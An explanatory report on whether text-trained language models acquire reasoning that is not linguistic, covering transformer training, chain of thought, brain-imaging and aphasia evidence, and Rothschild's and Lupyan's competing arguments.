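# Can training on language give language models abstract reasoning that is not linguistic?

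## What the question asks and how language models are trained

A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. For some years these models were known mainly for writing fluently, and they were bad at calculation. They are now good at arithmetic, logic and pattern induction, and in the autumn of 2026 they proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. People do this kind of work largely without using the brain areas that handle language. Language models have therefore become good at work that people do not seem to use language for, and it is not obvious how training mostly on text contributed.

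On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a batch of new mathematics from a model it had not yet released. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, put the number of results at 372 and singled out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is NP-hard. An efficient way of finding one would also give efficient solutions to a vast class of problems that most experts think have none. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

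Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, read the proof that night. Her messages, which Aaronson published, describe a construction unlike those already in the field ("some alien craziness") in a paper so badly written that she needed another AI's help to follow it. That combination is odd for a system trained mainly to predict prose. It suggests that a system can reason well and still write badly, though this is only one reader's first evening with the paper, and human mathematicians can write badly too.

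The other result is the Riemann hypothesis, which states, roughly, that the primes up to *n* are as evenly spread as if each whole number *x* had an independent chance of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime, with an error of about the square root of *n*. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had obtained with Anthropic's models, as Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. Persuasive wording cannot get an invalid proof past a proof checker, so the models must have done more than write plausibly.

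Friedrich and Friederici (2009) found in *Mathematical Logic in the Human Brain* that formulae engaged Broca's area, a classic language region, only selectively. Michalowski reported in *Separating logic and language* (2026) that people with severely impaired language can still reason logically. Neuroscientists distinguish the language network, the frontal and temporal areas that respond when people understand or produce language, from the multiple demand network, frontal and parietal areas that are active in many hard tasks, including arithmetic and logic. In this report, a non-linguistic task is one whose reasoning demands do not engage the language network in people, even if a model receives the task as text.

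### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes in tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits, brackets or line breaks. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, puts the usual rate at one to three tokens per word. Each token enters the network as a long list of numbers, and the network applies the same operations to numerals and nouns.

Engineers first train the network on next-token prediction. They take a passage from a large collection of text, the corpus, and have the network assign a probability to every token that might come next. In Rothschild's example, a trained model given "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy" puts most of the probability on "dog". The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability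 of one half and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The training procedure then shifts every weight in the network slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and it repeats this over trillions of tokens.

That formula has no term for reasoning, but it also does not restrict how a network lowers the penalty. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) observe in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that learning that "morning" often follows "Good" takes little more than counting. Counting does not help with "4,718 + 2,965 =", which may appear nowhere in the corpus, so a network that can add will predict what comes next better than one that has only stored the sums it met. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the last pages of a detective novel, where predicting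 the next word requires parsing the sentence and combining several kinds of reasoning. Training on prediction can therefore reward reasoning, but a low penalty does not show whether a particular network learned to add or learned a set of shortcuts that usually gives the right digits.

### Why models write out their steps

Nearly all language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second block of neurons then processes the result at each position. The model turns the top layer's output into probabilities for the next token. The designers fix the number of layers before training (GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96), and every token goes through all of them, whether the model is predicting "morning" after "Good" or the final digit of a long multiplication. A calculation that needs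 more successive steps than the layers allow cannot be done in one pass.

A model can work around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. To calculate 47 × 36, it can write 47 × 30 = 1410, then 47 × 6 = 282, then the total, 1692. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. Each token the model writes is fed back into the lowest layer, which makes a result from the top layer available to the lower layers. In a 96-layer model, writing a thousand tokens allows up to 96,000 successive layer operations, compared with 96 in a single pass.

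However, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas a single position has thousands of activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer). Attention also gives later positions access to the activations at earlier ones, so a model can carry a good deal of information forward without writing it down. Intermediate computation that stays in the activations is called latent reasoning. A model with a chain of thought can use both the written text and latent reasoning, so the text is an uncertain guide to how it reached an answer.

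Models trained only to predict text already gain something from a chain of thought, and further training makes the gain much larger. Next-token prediction comes first and takes up most of the training. A comparatively small amount of supervised training follows, in which the model sees examples of tasks such as summarising a document. Lupyan and colleagues stress that this works only on top of a large model that has already learned from prediction. A reasoning model then goes through reinforcement learning, usually on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result, a piece of code with tests, or a proof in Lean. The model writes many attempts at the same problem, the program marks them, and the training procedure makes the token sequences that ended in a correct answer more probable and the others less probable. Andrea Gregor de Varda, a neuroscientist at the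 Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), says in MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, "The models explore the problem space themselves."

In the simplest form of this training, the reward depends only on the final answer. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the steps leading to it are muddled or clear, so the training does not directly encourage the model to write steps that are readable, or even true. De Varda reports that chains of thought often contain errors and nonsensical passages even when the answer is correct.

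The length of the chain is more informative. De Varda and his colleagues gave reasoning models and human volunteers the same problems, of seven types, and compared the number of tokens the models wrote with the time people took. The models wrote more tokens on problems that took people longer. The same pattern held across the types of problem, with arithmetic the least demanding for both. So the number of tokens tracks difficulty. This does not show that the reasoning happens in the words, because writing a longer text also gives the network more passes through its layers, which might help whatever the words were.

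### Three roles for language

The most costly problems in that comparison, for people and models both, came from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Its puzzles show pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and then apply it to a new grid. To give such a puzzle to a language model, an experimenter can type the colours as digits. With 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red, a miniature puzzle might look like this (real ones usually have larger grids and several worked pairs):

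```
example input      example output
1 0 0              0 0 1
1 0 0              0 0 1
1 1 0              0 1 1

test input
0 2 2
0 2 0
0 2 0
```

The rule is to mirror the grid from left to right, so the top row of the answer is 2 2 0 and the other two rows stay as they are. The grids contain no English. Does a model that solves the puzzle use language to do it? The question has three parts, which can have different answers.

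One part of the question concerns training data. The model's training data probably includes a great deal of prose, some of it about mirrors and symmetry, and computer code that reverses lists. Language was therefore part of its training, even though the puzzle contains none. If a network trained only on grids solved the puzzle, it would have done so without any language in its training data.

The model's written output can also take different forms. The model may print the nine digits of the answer straight away, first write "each row is reversed", or copy out intermediate grids in digits without using English. Experimenters have some control over this. They can forbid the chain of thought, shorten it or replace it with something else, and check whether the answer gets worse.

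The internal format is the form in which the model's activations carry the rule after it reads the puzzle and before it prints the answer. This format is harder to identify because the output looks the same whichever one the model uses. A model that writes "each row is reversed" might have found the rule using a code that is the same for English, Chinese and Python, and only then put it into words. A model that writes only digits might still depend on activations it first learned for the words "left" and "reverse". Investigators therefore have to examine the network itself, for example by ablation, which means disabling or replacing chosen parts of it to see which abilities suffer.

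A system that produces a correct grid may therefore have plenty of language in its training data, no language in what it writes, and an internal format that nobody has established. Evidence about one of these roles does not carry over to the others. For instance, if a model fails when it is not allowed to write, this shows that it needed the extra passes or the stored digits, but not what its activations represent.

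### What "text-only" covers

Text includes more than natural language. The corpora that models learn from also contain program code, tables, chemical and mathematical formulae, records of chess games and drawings made of keyboard characters. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would likewise be text but not natural language. "Text-only" training means training on any of these written symbols, with no images, sound or action. If a text-only model reasons well about algebra, it might have learned to do so from the sentences in its corpus or from the equations and programs among them. Only an experiment that varies the mixture can determine how much each contributed.

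Most of the leading models of 2026 also train on images, and OpenAI did not say in its October announcement what data its mathematical model was trained on. Such models show what a system trained mainly on text can do, which is enough to raise the question, but they are poor evidence of what training on text alone can do. Testing a claim about text alone requires a model trained only on text at every stage, and such models are often older or smaller. They may therefore fail because they are too small or undertrained, where a stronger text-only model would succeed.

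A reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning can still count as text-only, because this training need not involve images or sound. But the training can add information that was not in the corpus, such as whether a proof checker accepts the model's proof or the result of running its code. If an ability appears only after reinforcement learning, then learning to predict text contributed to it but does not fully account for it.

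### Three views

One view is that language itself makes general reasoning possible. Lupyan and colleagues argue that its vocabulary gives any learner a stock of ready-made abstractions, and Rothschild argues that it describes situations so compactly that inference over them becomes tractable. A second view is that models learn from text to compute in a form that is not language. De Varda takes this position when he says that the internal computations of reasoning models probably run in an abstract, non-linguistic space. A third view is that text leaves out the foundations of human reasoning, above all core knowledge, the systems for representing things such as objects, places, number and agents that infants have before they speak.

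These views conflict less than their advocates sometimes suppose. Lupyan and colleagues make a claim about training data, and they say explicitly that the influence of language on people's perception and thought does not imply that people think in language. Someone could accept this and still agree with de Varda about the internal format. Rothschild goes further and calls natural language a medium of thought, which comes closer to a real conflict with de Varda. The view that text leaves out the foundations conflicts with both of the others over the training data, because it implies that text lacks some things a reasoner needs, however well a network learns to predict it.

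## How people reason when language is absent or damaged

The comparison between people and language models depends on the claim that people can infer a rule or draw a conclusion without the brain areas that handle language. If people reasoned in words and sentences, their language areas would be more active on logically harder problems, and people who lost language would also lose the ability to reason. Neuroscientists have tested the first prediction by scanning healthy adults, and the second by assessing reasoning in people with aphasia, an impairment of language caused by brain damage, for example from a stroke.

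### Locating the language network

To interpret a brain scan, a researcher must know which areas are the language areas, and anatomy is a poor guide. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, attribute much of the confusion about Broca's and Wernicke's areas to conflating speech with language and to identifying brain areas by location instead of function. The area Broca discovered plans the movements of speech. Some nearby areas in the left frontal lobe process words and grammar, and others respond to hard problems of almost any kind. A response "in Broca's area", like the one Friedrich and Friederici found for formulae, could come from any of these.

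Researchers therefore locate the language network separately in each person by measuring what it responds to. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Intuitive physical reasoning is not mediated by linguistic nor exclusively domain-general abstract representations*. In the scanner, the participant silently reads, one item at a time, either sentences of twelve words or strings of twelve pronounceable nonwords. Both require looking at letters and sounding them out, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar, so the difference between the two responses comes mostly from understanding language. Within five regions of the left hemisphere, defined from scans of 220 other people, the researchers select the 10% of voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that most reliably respond more to sentences than to nonwords. They treat those voxels as the person's language network and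 can then measure its response during any other task. The procedure takes about twelve minutes.

The same areas respond to speech, writing and sign. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these areas respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, and more strongly to those lists than to nonwords. The network is therefore sensitive to both grammar and word meaning. Theories of thinking in language hold that words or grammar carry the thought, so this network is a fair place to test them.

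A similar test locates the multiple demand network. Participants memorise either four or eight positions in a small grid, and the researchers select the voxels that respond more to eight than to four.

### Rules, syllogisms and patterns in the scanner

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, located both networks in 29 adults and gave them logical problems, with 17 to 23 people on each task. For rule induction, participants saw a short list of digits turn into another, say [5 7] into [7 5 7], and had to predict what the same rule would do to a new list. One example fits several rules. The rule might copy the last number to the front, copy the largest number to the front, or mirror the list around its first number. Each further list narrows the choice. The rule here was the mirror, so [8 4 2] becomes [2 4 8 4 2]. Other rules added 2 to every number or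 deleted repeats. After eight lists, the researchers revealed the rule in a diagram, and participants applied it to two more. Subtracting brain activity while applying the rule from brain activity while searching for it removes most of the activity due to reading digits and typing answers, and leaves the activity due to finding the rule.

In the deduction task, participants judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. Easy items used modus ponens, as in "If the block is large, it is not yellow; the block is large; so it is not yellow". Hard items used modus tollens, which requires reasoning backwards from the same first premise: the block is yellow, so it is not large. The two forms use nearly the same words, but people are slower and less accurate on modus tollens. In the matrix task, participants picked the odd one out of four geometric patterns. They could do the easy version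 almost at a glance, but the hard version required them to work out a rule that three of the patterns shared.

Kean and colleagues then measured how much the language network's activity rose in each comparison:

| Comparison | Extra response (% signal change) | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences over nonwords | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Finding a rule over applying it | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard over easy syllogisms | −0.04 | 0.71 |
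| Hard over easy matrices | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Finding a rule raised the network's activity, but only about a sixth as much as reading sentences did, and the total stayed at or below the level for nonwords. The abstract's statement that the network "is not engaged" is therefore a little too strong for induction, and "barely engaged" would be more exact. The small rise may have come from some people naming the digits to themselves or putting a guess into words, though the experiment did not test this.

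The result for syllogisms is harder to interpret because both forms consist of sentences, which the language network has to parse. The network responded to the easy syllogisms about as strongly as to ordinary sentences, and no more strongly to the harder ones. So it does not do the extra work that modus tollens requires, but subtracting one response from the other would also remove any contribution it made to the deduction in both forms. Half the items used invented words ("If the tep is ag"), and the result was the same. Kean and colleagues suspect that participants treated all the words as variables, extracted the bare structure of the sentences and passed it to another system.

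Magnetic stimulation, which briefly disturbs a patch of the brain from outside the skull, gives more direct evidence about cause. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* (Coetzee et al., 2023) found that it could disrupt the mechanisms of language without affecting reasoning, and vice versa.

Reasoning does activate areas outside the language network. Rule induction and hard matrices both raised activity strongly in the multiple demand network. Syllogisms did not, but a search of the whole brain found different frontal and parietal areas that responded more to modus tollens. Many neuroscientists had expected the multiple demand network to handle logic in general, and Fedorenko and colleagues had listed logical reasoning among its functions two years earlier. In the 2025 study of physical reasoning, participants watched an unstable tower of blocks and judged which side most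 of them would land on. The areas that responded did not overlap with the language network, and overlapped only partly with the multiple demand network. Several systems outside the language network are therefore involved in reasoning, and a finding about one need not hold for the others.

### Two men with almost no grammar

Kean and colleagues also tested two men, S.A. and G.S., with large lesions in the left frontal and temporal areas. Both scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. Given a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin", they had great trouble telling who had splashed whom. But on a paper version of the rule-induction task, S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither differed reliably from 40 healthy people of similar age. On a standard matrix test they solved 25 and 26 of the 30 problems, which put them 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the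 average for their ages. G.S. sketched some of the rules, including one that reverses the list, and Michalowski reports that the men also used gestures to express rules.

Kean and colleagues studied only two patients because they wanted people with profound impairments, who are rare. Anyone with a milder aphasia might be reasoning with whatever language remains. The small number matters less than it would in a drug trial, because if grammar were necessary for inferring rules of this kind, a man with almost no grammar could not have found 39 of 40. But two cases cannot establish how often reasoning survives such damage.

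The evidence on deduction is also incomplete. The men did not attempt the syllogisms, which are verbal, and the matrix problems involve both guessing a rule and eliminating the answers that break it. Kean and colleagues call for purely deductive tasks without words. Until someone runs them, the patients' results support the claim about induction better than the claim about deduction.

Fedorenko and colleagues describe other patients who have severe impairments of both words and grammar but can still do arithmetic, plan, reason about causes, work out what someone else believes and find their way around. In healthy people, the language network is largely inactive during arithmetic, the reading of computer code, memory tasks and thinking about other minds. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome or Down syndrome can have an intellectual disability but use language almost normally, as can some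 people whose reasoning is impaired by brain damage. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for any form of thought that researchers have tested. The evidence that language is not sufficient comes from people whose reasoning systems are damaged or developed atypically, so it leaves open what language can teach a learner without such impairments.

They also argue from the design of languages. Frequent words tend to be short, grammars keep related words close together, and most words have more than one meaning. Ambiguity lets a speaker reuse short words and leave out what the listener already knows, but it would be strange in a medium of thought, since people's thoughts do not seem ambiguous to them. These features are good evidence that communication shaped languages, but weaker evidence about thinking, because a code that developed for talking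 could still have come to be used for thought.

### Evidence that reasoning suffers without language

Lupyan and colleagues, who hold that language makes general reasoning possible, object that the brain-imaging work conflicts with a range of findings in cognitive science. One such finding is that many people with aphasia reason badly. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, examined 81 patients with left-hemisphere strokes who had taken the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The patient must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number from an examiner who says only "correct" or "incorrect" and occasionally changes the rule without warning. Patients without aphasia completed an average of 4.4 of the 6 sorts, and patients with aphasia 2.6. The seven patients with the type of aphasia that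 impairs comprehension most completed at most one. The review *Inner Speech* describes a similar result from 107 stroke patients on Raven's matrices, a test of pattern puzzles. Those with aphasia did worse, particularly on puzzles that required relating several features rather than matching a picture, and the impairment was associated with damage to the left temporal lobe.

Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke often damages both language areas and nearby areas for other abilities, so the two impairments will correlate even if neither causes the other. Baldo and colleagues' own figures make this plausible, since the average lesion was 126 cubic centimetres in the patients with aphasia and 35 in the rest. The difference in card sorting remained after they adjusted for lesion size, but they did not adjust for lesion location. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compared 227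 patients who had damage on one side of the brain with 165 healthy people, on a harder version of Raven's matrices. Only patients with frontal damage did worse, and the deficit was greater after damage on the right than on the left. That is difficult to explain if people solve the puzzles in words, because the language network is usually on the left.

Baldo and colleagues object that most of the patients in the case studies who lost language but could still reason had lost grammar, while keeping a good deal of word meaning and perhaps an inner voice. They argue that a better test would be patients with severe Wernicke's aphasia, who do badly even at matching single words to pictures and cannot produce meaningful speech. Such patients failed at card sorting. The objection predates the work with S.A. and G.S. but still applies to some extent, because Kean and colleagues base their argument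 about these two men mainly on their grammar. The scans partly answer the objection. The language network responds to word meaning as well as to grammar, yet it hardly responded when healthy people searched for the same kind of rule, which makes it harder to argue that S.A. and G.S. relied on inner words.

Experimenters can also temporarily disrupt healthy people's use of language by having them do a task while keeping their speech busy, for example by repeating syllables. Lupyan (2009) found that this kind of verbal interference made people worse at grouping things by a perceptual property, but not at grouping things that belong together in everyday life. A visuospatial interference task did not have this effect. People with aphasia show a similar pattern to people under verbal interference, and may fail to see, for example, that cherries and bricks are alike in colour.

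Doing two things at once is hard in any case, so the effect of a verbal task has to be compared with that of a non-verbal one. Kean and colleagues say a convincing experiment would need a non-verbal task that is as hard as the verbal one when people do it alone, a reliably larger disruption from the verbal task, and proof that the non-verbal task can disrupt something. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language and thought* describes an experiment in which verbal but not non-verbal interference disrupted people's reasoning about another person's false belief. When other researchers made the two interfering tasks more equal in difficulty, both disrupted this reasoning to a similar degree. Kean and colleagues add that repeating syllables occupies areas for articulating and hearing speech rather than the language network, so even a well-controlled effect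 might have nothing to do with words or grammar. They allow that people may use language for moments too brief for a brain scanner to detect.

Lupyan's experiment included a control, but how much it proves depends on whether the two tasks were equally hard. Even taken at face value, the experiment tested only attention to a single property, such as colour. That may well be part of abstract reasoning, as Lupyan and colleagues say, but it is quite different from inferring a rule or drawing a conclusion.

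### Learning to reason

Almost all the evidence so far comes from adults using abilities they already had. Lupyan and colleagues argue that the processing of sounds and grammar may become specialised and move into separate brain areas as people gain expertise in language. If so, finding separate areas in adults would reveal little about what the rest of the brain learned from language while that expertise was developing.

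Their best example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. Adults with aphasia show no pronounced deficit in it, but children born deaf who do not learn a conventional sign language struggle with it. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that language helps people develop the ability, since they learn what others think mainly by being told, and that adults can then use it without language. Something similar may hold for number. People who have no words for exact numbers find it hard to represent exact quantities, even in a culture that uses numbers all the time, while some adults with aphasia can still calculate. Fedorenko and colleagues would question whether a word is essential here, since the digit 9 condenses a group of nine objects as well as "nine" does, and working with digits does not engage the language network.

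Baldo and colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born deaf in a rural area. She had no language or schooling until she received hearing aids at 32, and afterwards she learned many words but very little grammar. Her scores were average or better at spotting what was missing from a picture and at copying designs with coloured blocks, but very poor at putting pictures in order to tell a story. On Raven's matrices, she solved every item that required her to complete a visual pattern, but only a fifth of those that required her to relate features to one another.

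S.A. and G.S. were good at much the same kind of problem that Chelsea did poorly on. One would expect this contrast if people need language to acquire relational reasoning but not to use it afterwards. Chelsea also missed school, however, which could explain the contrast instead. Her parents both scored in the normal range, although her mother had finished only sixth grade and her father ninth. This weakens the schooling explanation but does not rule it out, because six years of school is much more than none.

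Fedorenko and colleagues draw a different conclusion from language deprivation. Deaf children whose parents do not sign may go for years with little or no language. Some of their reasoning develops late, but they can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and build chains of cause and effect. The delays need not mean that thought requires words, because a child without language also misses most of what other people could have explained. Fedorenko and colleagues also point out that the language network is already separate from the reasoning systems in young children. However, this evidence comes from about the age of four, when most children have been talking for two years or more.

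Infants who do not yet speak would be a better test, but the results conflict. Some experimenters report that infants can already reason by elimination, ruling out one of two possibilities and concluding that the other is true. Others find that children as old as two and a half fail simple versions of this. They might fail because deduction depends on language, or only because the tasks require more memory and self-control than small children have.

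Kean and colleagues' claim does not cover how people learn to reason logically, and they list as an open question whether this learning requires exposure to language. They accept that language can help someone learn an abstract relation, but argue that this would not make language the medium of thought, any more than learning a concept from pictures means thinking with the visual system. S.A. lost his language at 45 and G.S. at 48. Both had spoken English since childhood, so their scores don't show whether someone who had never had a language would have learned to find such rules.

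## The view that language itself makes general reasoning possible

Researchers cannot ethically raise a child without language to see how well it learns to reason, but engineers can choose what a neural network learns from. They have trained networks on photographs, speech, driving, board games and text. Rothschild treats this work as one enormous experiment in cognitive science, although most of the people doing it had other aims. He thinks that only the networks trained extensively on natural language learned to reason well about many subjects, and that the language explains why.

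He takes this to support a guess that the philosopher Daniel Dennett made in *Kinds of Minds* (1996), that a mind with language may be so unlike a mind without it that "calling them both minds is a mistake". Dennett warns in the book that some of his questions will probably lead nowhere.

Dennett explains his reasons more clearly in an earlier lecture, *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994). He borrows from the psychologist Richard Gregory the idea that a well-designed tool makes its user more intelligent. Someone who uses a pair of scissors, for example, benefits from the thought that went into designing them. Dennett argues that words are also tools of this kind, and that through them each brain benefits from the work of millions of others. Words also give people something to inspect, so a speaker who has put a mistake into a sentence can go back over it at leisure.

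Dennett also had an answer to evidence like that from S.A. and G.S. He compared thinking without language to barefoot waterskiing, which people manage only briefly and only after preparing with skis. Both men had the equivalent preparation, since they lost their language as adults. In the same lecture, Dennett complained that AI researchers never said which abilities of their systems depended on having a natural language. Rothschild tries to identify those abilities.

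### Rothschild's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Only AI systems trained extensively on natural language reason well across domains.
2. A sentence can state what matters about a situation and leave out nearly everything else.
3. Without the irrelevant detail, prediction and inference take far less computation, little enough for present-day networks to learn them.
4. Training on language is therefore what makes general reasoning possible in present-day systems.

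This argument is an inference to the best explanation. The compactness of language is supposed to explain why the language-trained systems did so much better than the rest, so the argument's strength depends on how sound that comparison is and on whether there is a better explanation.

General reasoning here means drawing on several domains in a single inference, where a domain is a subject such as number, location, or the goals of other agents. Rothschild's standard is fairly low. A system meets it if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences in many domains without merely repeating its training text. In August 2024 he asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move towards the low side and might fall off, but did not consider that the roll might be standing on its end. The inference is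 mundane, but it combines facts about tables, rolls and gravity, and a system could hardly have stored the answer to every such question.

This ability goes beyond fluency. Rothschild imagines a machine that, when asked why American states have different birds as mascots, replies that birds build nests in many states. The reply is grammatical and roughly on topic, but useless. A system trained on text could in principle have learned to write only like that, so it was a real discovery that such training produces more.

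Rothschild pointed out in 2024 that networks trained without language recognise faces, drive cars and play go extremely well, but that each does only one kind of thing. Game-playing networks needed hundreds of hours of practice on each video game, whereas people use what they already know about objects and opponents to find a reasonable strategy quickly. He also listed logic and mathematics among the weaknesses of language models. The proofs that language models produced in 2026 have made that part of his assessment out of date, and they make the contrast between language models and these narrower networks stronger than he claimed.

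### The stolen bicycle

Rothschild illustrates how compact language is by comparing two ways someone could tell him about a theft, a video and the sentence "your bicycle has been stolen". He counts 192 bits for the sentence, at 8 bits for each of its 24 letters, though including the four spaces would make it 224. He assumes a low-quality video at 100 kilobytes per second, so 15 seconds take 1.5 million bytes, or 12 million bits, which is more than 50,000 times the size of the sentence.

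He adds that the same amount of data would hold all of *War and Peace*. This is a slip, though it does not affect his argument. By his own figure, the novel takes up about 3 megabytes, twice as much as the video, so only half of it would fit unless the text were compressed.

File size is only a rough guide to how hard something is to predict. A long video of a blank wall is easy to predict, however many pixels it has. Rothschild acknowledges in a footnote that the difficulty depends on how probability is spread over the possibilities rather than how many there are. But his video figure already assumes compression, which removes much of what is predictable. At 25 frames per second, 100 kilobytes per second is about 32,000 bits per frame, whereas a token carries at most about 17.

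Most of those 32,000 bits describe details like the texture of the pavement and the movement of leaves. Most of the penalty for a network trained to predict every pixel comes from these details, so it can improve its score a great deal without inferring that the man with the bolt cutter wants the bicycle. A network trained on text has little to infer except what the man wants when it predicts the next word after "He took out a bolt cutter and cut the".

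Compactness alone does not produce general reasoning, however. Chess notation is even more compact than English. "Nf3" records a knight's move in three characters. But chess notation cannot express that a player resigned because she had a train to catch, so a network trained only on it cannot learn how chess relates to anything else. Number systems and musical notation are limited in the same way.

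Language is unusual because it is both compact and able to describe nearly anything. Breadth alone is not enough. Video can also show almost any event, and a large enough neural network can approximate any well-behaved function even without language. A similar idea appeared earlier in psychology, where Lupyan and Bergen suggested in 2016 that language highlights what matters for a task by collapsing people's rich mental spaces into simpler, more discrete ones.

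A network can learn to discard detail on its own, as image-recognition networks do. Rothschild answers that such a network must first find the categories that are useful for prediction and then make inferences with them. In text, much of the work of finding those categories has already been done.

Whether a detail is irrelevant also depends on what one wants to know. "Your bicycle has been stolen" is enough for the owner, but a video would be more useful to the police. In March 2026 the news site The Decoder reported on researchers from Meta and New York University who call text a lossy compression of reality and see this as a reason against training mainly on language. *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, by Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues, summarises a 2025 symposium at which the psychologist Anna Ivanova reported that language models knew a surprising amount about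 social concepts but consistently had gaps in physical and spatial knowledge. One would expect roughly these gaps if writers leave out what their readers can see for themselves. The benefit that Rothschild describes therefore has a drawback, which probably varies from one domain to another.

### Abstractions that other people worked out

The word "stolen" leaves out detail and also classifies an event by ownership and permission. A camera outside the office can record a man cutting a lock and riding away, but not whether he is a thief or an owner who has lost his key, so shrinking the video file would never produce that classification.

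Lupyan and colleagues base their case on this second property of language. They argue that many people develop a vocabulary over many generations, and that its categories are much easier to learn than to invent. Their main example is number words. Hardly anyone could invent a system of words for exact quantities, but children pick one up along with the rest of their language. Every language contains thousands of such abstractions. Experiments provide some support. People learn a category more easily when it has a name, or when its parts are easy to name, even if they see the same examples.

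A language model learns these categories from its corpus without anyone explaining them. What people write depends partly on how the world is and partly on the categories they use to describe it, so a network predicts text better if it captures both. Lupyan and colleagues conclude that a powerful enough network recovers a compressed model of the world "through human eyes". They point out that language models reproduce many human judgements about how sensations relate to one another and answer questions about cause and effect that researchers had thought no learner could answer by passive observation.

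The model also acquires abilities that many theorists regarded as prerequisites for language. One is systematicity, which means that anyone who understands "Mary loves John" can also understand "John loves Mary". A transformer is hardly systematic before training and becomes much more so through exposure to language. This weakens the argument that a learner must be able to reason before it can learn a language, at least for learners that get as much text as these models do.

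The success with causes may have another explanation, though. Books report what happened when someone intervened, for instance when doctors gave one group of patients a drug and another a placebo. A model that reads the report learns the result of an experiment it could never have run. Its answer may be right because the text contained the conclusion. In that case, the answer shows little about whether the model can work out causes for itself.

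### Rival explanations

The same problem affects Rothschild's argument. Text is a compact code, but it is also a record of people reasoning, in proofs, diagnoses, legal arguments and everyday disputes. A video camera records events, but not conclusions drawn from them. Language models may therefore reason well mainly because they have learned from billions of examples of reasoning, and much less because the code is compact. Rothschild comes close to granting this when he says that the benefit comes from exposure to a great deal of information in language, and not from language alone.

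One could test these explanations against each other by training a model only on plain captions of everyday events, such as "a man cuts a lock" and "a man rides away on a bicycle". The captions would be compact and use inherited categories, but they would contain no arguments. If the model still learned to reason across domains, that would strongly support Rothschild's explanation. If it did not, the recorded reasoning would look more important.

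This rival explanation also fits the view that people use language mainly to communicate. Benjamin Riley had argued in *The Verge* that language models cannot reason, because language and thought use separate brain networks. The pseudonymous blogger rollofthedice2 replied in *The Larger Language Mistake* that a code for sharing thoughts has to preserve much of their structure, so a network could learn that structure from the code even if people think in other brain areas. That seems right, and it means that the success of language models cannot by itself decide between Rothschild and the neuroscientists who regard language as a tool for communication, because both can explain it.

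Money is another possible explanation. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), Tenenbaum complains that the technology industry has concentrated on scaling up a single architecture, the transformer trained on language. The business news site Quartz calls world models, which learn to simulate how an environment changes, "a side bet" compared with the tens of billions going into language models. Yang, Walker and colleagues observed in *Position* (2024), a paper on learning from video, that the internet has plenty of both text and video, but researchers have not used them equally.

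Investors funded language models partly because the models already worked, so some of the imbalance in investment results from the success Rothschild wants to explain. He can also point out that video games and driving attracted a lot of commercial research and still produced specialized systems, although most of those projects aimed to build such systems. He denies that the systems are narrow merely because their designers wanted them to be. His best evidence is video prediction, which would require knowledge of objects, causes and agents, but a shortage of investment is also hardest to rule out as the explanation there.

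The two kinds of system also face different tests in this comparison. A network without language cannot answer the question about the toilet roll, whatever it has learned about round objects. Language models are mostly given tasks that can be put into words. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott thinks this difficulty is unavoidable for a model that handles only text. He argues in *Language models and the ineffable* that if a researcher can express something as a written question and answer, a model might in principle learn it from writing. Written tests are therefore least likely to reveal the abilities that language conveys worst.

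Lupyan and colleagues say that the most direct test would be to systematically compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, using non-linguistic versions of the tasks. They predict that the networks without language would match the kinds of intelligence found in animals, often more efficiently. They expect the same networks to struggle with sophisticated reasoning about other minds, with analogies, and with learning the many skills that have nothing to do with survival. A fair comparison would also have to match the amount of computing and the range of situations in the data. Existing systems differ in all these respects, so the fact that language models came first is fairly weak evidence that language was necessary.

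### What would refute the claim

Rothschild insists that his claim is empirical. He would give it up if any system without language performed a task that seemed to require strong general reasoning. One example would be a video system, with no language model inside it and no language in its training, that regularly continued videos in ways that required strong reasoning about causes, agents and numbers. Another would be a game-playing system that learned new video games and board games about as fast as people do.

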